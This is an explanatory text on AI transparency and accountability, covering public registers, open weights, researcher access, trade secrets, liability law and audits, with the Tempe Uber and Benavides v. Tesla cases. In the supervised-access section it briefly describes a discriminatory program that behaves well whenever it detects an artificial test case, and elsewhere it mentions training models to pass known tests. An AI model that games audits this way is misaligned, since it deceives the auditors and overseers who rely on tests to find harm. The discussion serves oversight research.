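By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by that March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. But the target left out tools identified after March, as well as the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments. Departments also identified their own tools, so outsiders can't tell how many they missed.

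Publication is even less complete outside central government. In June 2026 the organisation filter in the online collection *Algorithmic transparency records* listed 37 organisations, including nine councils and two police entries. The UK has more than 300 councils and more than 40 police forces. These bodies make some of the decisions people would most want to check, such as whose face to scan in a crowd, but the government only encourages them to publish records.

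The Committee's verdict is therefore no longer quite fair to central government, but it still applies to much of local government and policing. In September 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group still described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable, in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

A register also helps only those who know to look for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't realise that AI affects them, so including a link to the relevant record in each decision letter might do more good than adding many more records to the register.

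### The EU's missing database

The EU's register has a firmer legal basis, but it doesn't exist yet. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, a provider must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register the systems they use, but private deployers don't have to. Anna, the loan applicant, will be able to look up the credit-scoring program in the register but not check whether her bank uses it.

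Most of the database will be public. According to SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration*, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Secrecy can be easiest to justify for these uses, but they also give the state great power over people who can rarely choose to deal with anyone else.

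Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. A trial version, the European Commission's *Deployments*, listed 22 uses of high-risk systems in August 2026, but they appear to be test entries. One belongs to "Demo Deployer", and another lists the police in The Hague as using an education product called VisionAI 3000.

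The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not the article on registration, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. Henning points out that companies might therefore have had to register by then, in a database that wasn't ready. As with Anna's right to an explanation under Article 86, the more natural reading is that companies have nothing to register until December 2027.

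Parliament and the Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Industry had largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The critics had the better argument, because without a register entry outsiders would not know that the provider had made a judgement worth questioning.

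The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial" for public accountability, although providers now have to enter less information. The register may still open without many of the systems people already deal with, because high-risk systems on the market before the rules begin are exempt.

### Weights, code and data

A register entry describes a system, whereas open release lets outsiders examine the system itself. The developer of an AI model can release its weights, code, training data or any combination of them.

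| Released | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to any test, and what happens inside it | What it learned from, and how |
| Code for training and running the model | The training method, the goal the developer set, programming errors | How the finished model behaves |
| Training data | Missing groups, private or copyrighted material, answers to test questions | How the model used the data |

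Amazon's experimental program for screening job applications shows how access to a system's weights, training data and code could help a researcher investigate bias. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned to mark down women after being trained on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. With the weights, a researcher could have submitted pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex and measured the bias. The data would have suggested where the bias came from, and the code would have shown whether Amazon had tried to correct it. With all three, the researcher could have retrained the program on better data to see whether the bias went away.

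Developers often call a model "open source" when they have released only the weights, a practice critics call open-washing. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined more than 45 generative AI systems in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) and found that many were "open weight" at best. Meta, for example, described its Llama models as open source, although their licence required very large competitors to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, rejected the description.

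The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, but not always the data itself. Some open-source advocates thought this too weak, since nobody can fully check a description of data they can't see. Its defenders replied that developers can't legally republish medical records or many copyrighted books, so a stricter definition would exclude useful models. Developers can sometimes release everything, as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has done with its OLMo models.

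The open-source label also has legal value, because the AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, but not its training data. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data, but can otherwise disclose little about how it built the model.

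Even when a company releases a model in full, outsiders can inspect only that version. The company's public chatbot may run on a newer model with hidden instructions and extra filters, so tests of the downloaded model may not predict what customers see.

### Supervised access

A company that won't publish information about its systems can show it to selected outsiders instead. The EU's Digital Services Act makes this compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who want data that isn't public apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections.

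If the regulator approves the researchers' request, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously threaten security or confidential information, including trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to answer the researchers' question, and the regulator decides. This is a good design because a company can protect a real secret but can't simply refuse to co-operate.

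The detailed rules for this procedure took effect only in October 2025. That December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to publicly available data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers.

The AI Act gives independent researchers no equivalent right. Authorities can inspect a high-risk system's documents and data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. But a university team that suspected Anna's score was biased would have to persuade an authority to investigate or persuade the agency to co-operate.

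How much an outsider can find also depends on the kind of access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model may miss serious faults. Access to the weights allows a more thorough search, and access to the documents and training data tells the auditor where to look. The program described earlier, which discriminated by race but behaved well whenever it detected an artificial test case, could easily pass an audit made up of such cases, but an auditor with access to the code could find the part that switches its behavior.

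### Trade secrets

A trade secret protects a firm from rivals who would copy its work without paying for the research. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept this purpose but think it justifies much less secrecy than companies and authorities claim.

Protecting commercial innovation does not justify secrecy when a public body builds a program itself. It is a weak justification when the body pays a company to design a program to order, because the public has already paid for the innovation. It is a stronger one when a council buys a standard product that the company also sells to others.

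Secrecy can also last too long. Rivals can usually buy a machine and take it apart, which limits how long its maker can keep a trade secret. They can't do this with a credit-scoring program, because each applicant sees only one result. The scoring agency may also have data that nobody else can get, so it could keep its secret long after recovering its costs. Moreover, secrecy encourages useful innovation only if buyers can recognise a good product, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that buyers may not know how good these systems are even after using them.

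Developers have a strong argument for secrecy because disclosure is irreversible. A regulator that orders too little disclosure can order more later, but it can't take back information that competitors have already read. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that patents and copyright can sometimes replace secrecy, but patent law excludes many mathematical methods, and copyright protects a program's text but not the idea behind it. A small firm with one good model may therefore have no protection except secrecy.

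This is a good argument against publishing a formula but a poor one against publishing its error rate, because a rival could learn almost nothing from that rate about how to build the formula. In the EU, the company also no longer makes the final decision about what Anna may learn.

### Gaming by the people being judged

Authorities often argue that people would cheat if they knew the rules. Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" only for behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of this only under four conditions:

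- The program relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- The change costs them less than they stand to gain.
- The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

In Anna's case, the agency awards three points for each year at the same address, up to ten years. If she knew this, she could falsely give her parents' address, where she is still registered after ten years, and gain 24 points. That would raise her score from 35 to 59, above the bank's threshold of 50. All four conditions hold, so the agency has some reason to keep this rule secret, though checking addresses would be better.

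Her missed payment is different because she can't undo it. If the rule persuaded her to pay future bills on time, she would become a better risk, which is what the bank wants. Applicants also have no control over the agency's training data, its choice of model or the goal it set, so the agency can describe these without any risk of gaming.

New York City uses priority rules and random numbers to match pupils to schools. According to Cofone and Strandburg, officials have justified secrecy about the process partly by saying that parents would game it. Understanding the process better might well lead parents to adjust their choices, but it wouldn't let them change the random numbers.

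The worry is much more serious in fraud control. If a tax office revealed that it never checks expense claims below £500, it would receive many claims just below that amount. Organised fraudsters also make the third condition easier to meet, since one of them can work out a trick and sell it to thousands. Even without disclosure, Uber drivers shared what they knew in online groups and found ways to exploit the company's software, and Uber kept updating it to close the loopholes. Cofone and Strandburg propose showing exploitable rules to an auditor or oversight body instead of the public.

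### Security

Security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Openness also lets friendly experts find faults before attackers do. Many researchers who find a software flaw tell its maker privately and publish the details after a set period, often 90 days, by which time the maker should have fixed it.

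Publishing a system's design and keeping only a key secret works less well for AI models. If a key leaks, its owner can change it. But the weaknesses of a driverless car's vision system lie in its weights, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate which pattern on a road sign will fool the car. Fixing this may mean retraining the system and updating every vehicle, and the new version may have similar weaknesses.

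Releasing a model's weights is riskier when the model is powerful and general-purpose. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Defenders of open release argue that researchers and small companies also need good models, partly to protect themselves, and that keeping the best models in a few companies' hands is risky too. They may be right about many models, but because release can't be undone, it seems reasonable to test a model's most dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.

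None of this justifies keeping everything about a system secret. The argument about vision systems applies to weights and perhaps code, but gives little reason to withhold the number of accidents a car has had. Security can also matter for registers, since an entry that names a department's software and its exact version could help a hacker. Leaving out the version number would often be enough. The UK government is studying how to balance its transparency records against cyber threats, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

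### Privacy

Privacy is the best reason not to publish training data or individual logs. A benefits program's data could reveal who is ill, in debt or separated from a partner. Removing names may not help much if a neighbour can recognise a family of six that moved to the village in March. Releasing a model's weights can also expose people, because models sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data.

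Statistics about groups carry less risk, though an authority may need to combine or leave out very small groups. Producing the statistics is the harder problem, because comparing a program's errors by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive.

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem by letting providers and deployers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The company must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. These safeguards protect people, but they also make it hard for an outside researcher to check the company's calculations. The amendments don't oblige deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.

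### Using errors to decide who must disclose more

An authority may be right that disclosure would let people game its system and still have something to hide. Cofone and Strandburg call this a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for problems that can arise when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. They regard public authorities, and private companies in some contexts, as acting for the public. Such a decision-maker might choose a program because it is cheap, or because its mistakes fall on people who rarely complain, and the public couldn't detect this if the program were secret.

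One proposal is to start with information that is safe to disclose: how often the program is wrong, in which direction and for whom. A suspicious pattern creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the decision-maker must justify the pattern or reveal more.

Suppose a council uses a program to suspend benefit claims that look incorrect. In a trial, officials check every claim by hand, so the council knows which of the program's decisions were right. A false positive is a correct claim that the program suspends, and a false negative is an incorrect claim that it lets through.

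| | Group A: long-term residents | Group B: recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 900 | 900 |
| Incorrect claims | 100 | 100 |
| False positives | 36 (4% of correct claims) | 90 (10% of correct claims) |
| False negatives | 64 (64% of incorrect claims) | 10 (10% of incorrect claims) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The council could truthfully advertise that the program is 90% accurate for both groups, even though it is two and a half times as likely to suspend a correct claim from a recent immigrant as one from a long-term resident. It also misses most of the incorrect claims from long-term residents. The program seems to require less evidence to suspend an immigrant's claim. The council may not object to this disparity if immigrants seldom appeal.

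Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, the council would have to explain this. It might, for example, have worse records for people who arrived recently. Without a good explanation, it might have to disclose the training data's characteristics and the program's goal, neither of which claimants can game. It could then show an auditor the exact rules. The table doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and Cofone and Strandburg don't treat it as proof.

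Developers could object that an unbiased program can produce a suspicious table when incorrect claims are more common in one group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims in group A were incorrect, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose too that, in both groups, the program suspends 60% of the incorrect claims and 60% of the claims it suspends are incorrect. In group A it would suspend 100 claims, including 40 of the 900 correct ones, or 4.4%. In group B it would suspend 200, including 80 of the 800 correct ones, or 10%. The false positive rate is more than twice as high for group B, even though the program catches the same share of incorrect claims in both groups and its suspensions are equally reliable.

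This shows why the presumption has to be rebuttable. The test still works, because the council could publish the groups' different rates of incorrect claims as its explanation. It would need evidence that the rates really differ, because if officials had always checked immigrants more often, they would have found more of their mistakes. An imbalance between the two kinds of error can also be deliberate and right. For example, a driverless car should brake for some plastic bags if that helps it avoid hitting a child.

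A more serious practical weakness of the test is that the decision-maker often doesn't know the true error rates. A bank sees which of its borrowers default, but it never learns whether Anna, whom it refused, would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but that costs money, and a bank with something to hide has little reason to try. The decision-maker also compiles the table and chooses the groups, so someone independent needs to check its work.

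### Who should see what

Disclosure doesn't have to be all or nothing. Cofone and Strandburg recommend different disclosures for different audiences. For the council's benefits program, the arrangement might look like this:

| Audience | What it sees | Why it doesn't see more |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The program's purpose and supplier, the kinds of data it uses, its error rates by group, how to complain, and a list of what the council withholds and why | Exact rules would help fraudsters, and case files would expose claimants |
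| Vetted auditors and researchers | The program, its rules and anonymised cases, in a secure setting | They rarely need names |
| The regulator | Anything it needs, including individual files, source code and the contract | It has legal powers to demand information and must keep it confidential |

Because the council lists what it withholds, a journalist or claimant can challenge its reasons for secrecy. Similarly, readers of an American crash report with a blank narrative can at least tell that there is a narrative to request.

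This arrangement works only if regulators can use what they receive. When the Committee on Standards in Public Life wrote to 49 British regulators in 2023, 25 replied, and some said that tight budgets limited what they could do about AI. The rail regulator had made no changes, partly because it lacked in-house skills. If a company sent such a regulator ten thousand pages, the regulator might be unable to assess them. Auditors chosen and paid by the company may be too lenient because they want to be hired again.

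The US administration has refused to release information on its framework for testing frontier AI models, leaving the public with almost no information about it. Some secrecy about testing is easy to defend. Testers shouldn't publish the questions they use to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Developers could also train a model to pass a test they had seen. In addition, companies share details of unreleased models that their rivals would want.

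These reasons don't justify withholding which agencies run the tests, which companies take part, what happens if a model fails, or how many releases the government has delayed. Participating developers presumably know some of this, so secrecy mainly keeps it from the public and companies outside the framework.

Officials have already forced Anthropic to withdraw models temporarily, and if they were stricter with a company they disliked, outsiders would struggle to notice. A congressional committee or an inspector general with the right security clearance could examine individual decisions, and the government could publish the general rules without revealing any test questions. An error table would help much less here than it does for the council, because the government tests too few models to show a convincing pattern.

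## Who has to answer when a system causes harm

Investigators can establish almost everything about an accident without anyone having to answer for it. Good records show what the system did and who built, sold and ran it, but a forum, in Bovens's sense, still has to decide which of those people must explain themselves and what happens if their explanation is inadequate. That decision is difficult when several firms share control of the system, and easy to get wrong when a human was present, because that person is the easiest to blame.

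### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

The car kept an excellent log, which the NTSB used to work out that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. When it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a built-in delay stopped it from braking for another second. Uber had added the delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and was relying on the safety driver to step in.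 Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight among the contributing factors. But the NTSB cannot punish anyone. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

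In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447, who lost control of their aircraft in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and they had to fly manually.

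Vasquez fits the description imperfectly, because some of the blame was hers. Uber paid her to watch the road, and an attentive driver might well have avoided the crash. But Uber was also to blame, because it gave one person a job that people are known to do badly, since attention fades when a machine almost never fails. Those who chose the one-second delay and those who removed the second crew member never had to defend their decisions in a criminal court.

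The same thing could happen in a bank. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require deployers to put a person in charge of oversight. If Anna's credit score is wrong, her bank may find it convenient to blame the loan officer for not noticing, although experiments suggest that people in that position often miss such errors.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for things they could foresee and control. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that keeps learning can fully foresee or control what it will do, and the machine itself can't bear responsibility.

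Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) discusses who is responsible when an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers had warned that it might make mistakes, the commander never ordered the attack, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war.

The main question is how much control someone must have over a system to be responsible for the harm it causes. When a tiger bites someone, we blame the owner for keeping it, even though the owner couldn't predict whom it would bite. A company that puts an unpredictable car on public streets knowingly makes a similar choice. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such cases.

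That answers much of Matthias's argument but probably not all of it. Suppose a company tests its car thoroughly and honestly reports the remaining risks to the regulator, which accepts them because the car is much safer than human drivers. The car then kills someone in a situation no one had imagined. It seems unfair to blame the company for releasing the car, because that decision was reasonable.

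But blame isn't the only thing a victim's family might want. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate the question of who is culpable from the question of who has to give an account. The company in this example can still have to explain what happened, pay compensation and fix the software, and the law has long imposed duties like these on manufacturers who did nothing blameworthy. A gap in blame may therefore be real and still be tolerable, as long as there is no gap in answering. (Tempe doesn't seem to be a case of either. The NTSB traced the failure to decisions that people at Uber had made, and the missing part was a forum willing to act on them.)

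### One crash under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the fullest attempt to close such gaps by statute. Suppose that in 2028 Priya is reading in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself along a motorway near Bristol. The car changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist, who is badly hurt.

The motorcyclist's family can find out at once which company has to answer. The Act deals with the problem of many hands by requiring each authorised vehicle to have, at all times, an "authorised self-driving entity" listed on a public register. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive itself safely and legally, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to do the job. Even if one supplier made the radar and another trained the vision software, the registered company still has to answer to the regulator.

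Priya is the "user-in-charge", and she commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. Her immunity has limits:

- It ends if the car asks her to take over and she fails to do so in the time allowed. Even then she keeps it if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her silence.
- It doesn't cover the condition of the car, unpaid tolls, or bad parking if she then walks away.
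- She loses it if she has tampered with the equipment to make the system work where it isn't authorised.

If the car hands control back to Priya when it is already heading for the motorcycle, she is protected as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to. This is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But in a criminal trial, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no demand to take over had run out. The proof is in the car's data, which the company may control.

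The minister, in practice a government department, can send the company an information notice demanding documents and data in a specified form. An interview notice requires the company to make available for questioning a member of staff, who may be an engineer in California with no other link to Britain. Interviewees have a reason to talk, because prosecutors generally can't use their answers against them except in cases about lying or withholding information.

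The heaviest penalties are for deceiving the regulator. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the rules or a notice require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. If the company had known that its cars overlooked motorcycles and left this out of its application, a court could impose the longer sentence. Concealing the facts only after the crash, as Cruise did, would carry up to five years unless somebody else got hurt as a result.

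Because a company can't be imprisoned, the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the offence, so does the individual, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. As the sections are worded, the individual seems to be open to prosecution for the 14-year offence too. Senior managers are liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. At Cruise, nobody thought it was their job to tell the regulators about the dragging. Under the British scheme, the nominated individual would be responsible for that information, and the risk of prosecution would give them a strong reason to ask colleagues what they knew.

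The minister can also fine the company, order it to fix the fault or compensate road users, or suspend the authorisation. Suspension is likely to worry the company more than a fine, because its expensive fleet could no longer legally drive itself.

Separate inspectors would investigate why the car hit the motorcyclist. They may not give an opinion on blame or liability, although a reader may be able to infer one from their findings. They can demand evidence from anyone, including the police, and can insist on interviewing a witness before the police do. They take direction only from more senior inspectors, which protects their work from interference. But they are civil servants, and the minister who appoints them also authorises the vehicles. An inspector who concluded that the government should never have authorised Priya's car would be criticising the people who set the terms of the job.

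Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first, without waiting for experts to agree about the software, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation because the UK Parliament left many of the details to secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers make under an Act. The government expects the full scheme to operate in the second half of 2027.

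| Part of the scheme | What the Act already settles | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The self-driving test, one responsible company, a public register | Detailed requirements for companies and vehicles, and safety principles that both Houses must approve |
| Information | Notices, offences and prison terms | The duty to nominate an individual, and rules on which data companies must share routinely |
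| Journeys with nobody in charge | A licensed operator must deal with problems on the way | The licensing scheme itself |
| Fines | The power to impose them, including for each day a failure continues | The maximum amounts |
| Inspectors | Their powers and their no-blame purpose | Whether they publish their reports, and whether courts may use them |

No minister can authorise a vehicle until the safety principles are in force, so for the moment the immunity protects nobody.

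A more lasting limit is that the Act counts a vehicle as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to step in. A driver using Autopilot has to keep watch in this way, as Vasquez did. The Act therefore gives none of Priya's protection to people who supervise an imperfect machine, though they are the most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone.

The Act also gives the victim little access to the evidence. Officials commit an offence if they share information a company has given them without legal authority, and a motorcyclist who wants to see the car's data may have to ask a court.

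### What a victim has to prove in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law on compensation for harm caused by defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that go on sale after that date, so most cars now on the road stay under the old rules.

Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether the buyer gets it inside a car or over the internet. The old law was unclear about whether software was a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by their later updates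 or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

If the motorcyclist had been hurt in Spain by a car sold in 2027, the harder task would be to prove a defect in software that only the maker understands. The directive helps by letting a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the material in a form that people can understand.

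The court must also presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

A claimant who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. This division of work is sensible because the company has logs and engineers that an injured motorcyclist lacks.

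The second item on the list also lets people who are harmed use the AI Act's duties in their own claims. If a provider had to keep logs to prevent a certain harm and didn't, a victim of that harm could use the breach to establish the defect. It is uncertain how far courts will accept this, since a company can argue that a missing log does not itself cause harm.

Anna can't get compensation under the directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It doesn't cover a wrongful refusal of credit, or discrimination by itself.

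The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped Anna more. It covered claims based on fault, possibly including claims about discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a company's breach of duty and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Critics had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act already did enough, which is reasonable for car crashes but not for credit scores. Anna has to rely on national law and on the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for breaches but requires her to prove her loss.

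### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Rules on evidence can decide who answers for a crash, as an American case shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

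When a Tesla crashes, it normally sends the company a "snapshot" of data recording what its cameras detected and what its software was planning. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, traces what happened to the snapshot from one fatal crash. The car uploaded it right after the collision, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard. Two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a drive of data and told him it was corrupted.

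The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its index for the car's identifiers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. It maintained this through two hearings in 2024. That summer the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the police and turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who took data from wrecked Teslas as a hobby. He searched a copy of the chip and within minutes found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

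The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in their favour or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused both requests in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had had the data all along and had been negligent in failing to find it, but she wasn't persuaded that it had withheld the data deliberately. The plaintiffs now had the data, and the trial was three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused them, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

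Several press accounts go further than the judge did. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, for example, reports that she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. That conflicts with her April 2025 order and may come from a different Florida case. Her finding that the plaintiffs hadn't proved bad faith doesn't show that the mistake was innocent, because the standard of proof is very high. An Autopilot manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database.

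The recovered data didn't settle who was responsible. A video built from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, that is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company, since it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had detected the obstacle and never warned him. They also argued that the radar logs showed the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. The difference matters. With the half-second reaction and hard braking of the invented taxi, a car at that speed needs about 225 feet to stop, so detection at 350 feet would have been early enough and detection at 170 feet would not. (McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, as the NTSB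 later found in the Katy crash.)

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

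Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and a later news search found no ruling.

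The Washington Legal Foundation and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap looks like the more dangerous argument for the plaintiffs, but its effect depends on which figure the court multiplies. If the court uses the full $129 million in compensation, the cap is $387 million, well above the punitive award. If it uses only Tesla's share, the cap is about $129 million, which would cut the total from $243 million to roughly $172 million.

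Such verdicts are rare. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pattern of confidential settlements shortly before trial. It also suggests that Tesla lost the only time it let a jury decide, but Thadani and Siddiqui count two earlier trials that Tesla won. Most of these cases still end quietly. The Benavides family and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential offer because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

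The plaintiffs also needed a good deal of luck, more than they would have needed under different rules. The police had kept the computers for five years, and a hacker who could extract the data was available. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't do the same for a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened access to the data.

| | The Florida court in *Benavides* | UK Automated Vehicles Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
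|---|---|---|---|
| Who demands the data | The victims, through the court | The minister | The victims, through the court |
| If the company fails to produce it | It pays the costs; worse follows only if the victims prove bad faith | It commits a crime, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions | The court presumes that the product was defective, unless the company rebuts this |
| Who gains from a lost file | Often the company | Nobody, if the company was careless | The victims |

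The comparison is a little too favourable to the British Act, which wouldn't apply to Autopilot, and no court has yet tested the EU's rule. Still, the table's last row matters most for how companies behave, because a company that expects to lose a case when a file goes missing will index its files better.

### Audits as a forum

Courts act after somebody has been hurt. An independent auditor can question a company earlier and ask things a victim wouldn't know to ask. Whether this makes the company accountable depends on who pays the auditor, what the auditor is allowed to see, and what happens if the audit finds a problem.

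The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

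AI audits have the same conflict of interest, and a similar reform would probably help, but it would be harder to carry out. Competent auditors may disagree about what a fair credit score is, so checking an AI audit is harder than having a second team measure smoke from the same chimney. There are also few qualified AI auditors to assign at random.

An auditor who can only send queries to a system may miss serious faults, as Casper and colleagues argued. The scope of the audit matters as much, and the client often sets it. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. The policy researcher Alex Engler objected that the audit had covered only one narrow use of the company's products. A reader of the announcement could easily have thought it covered them all.

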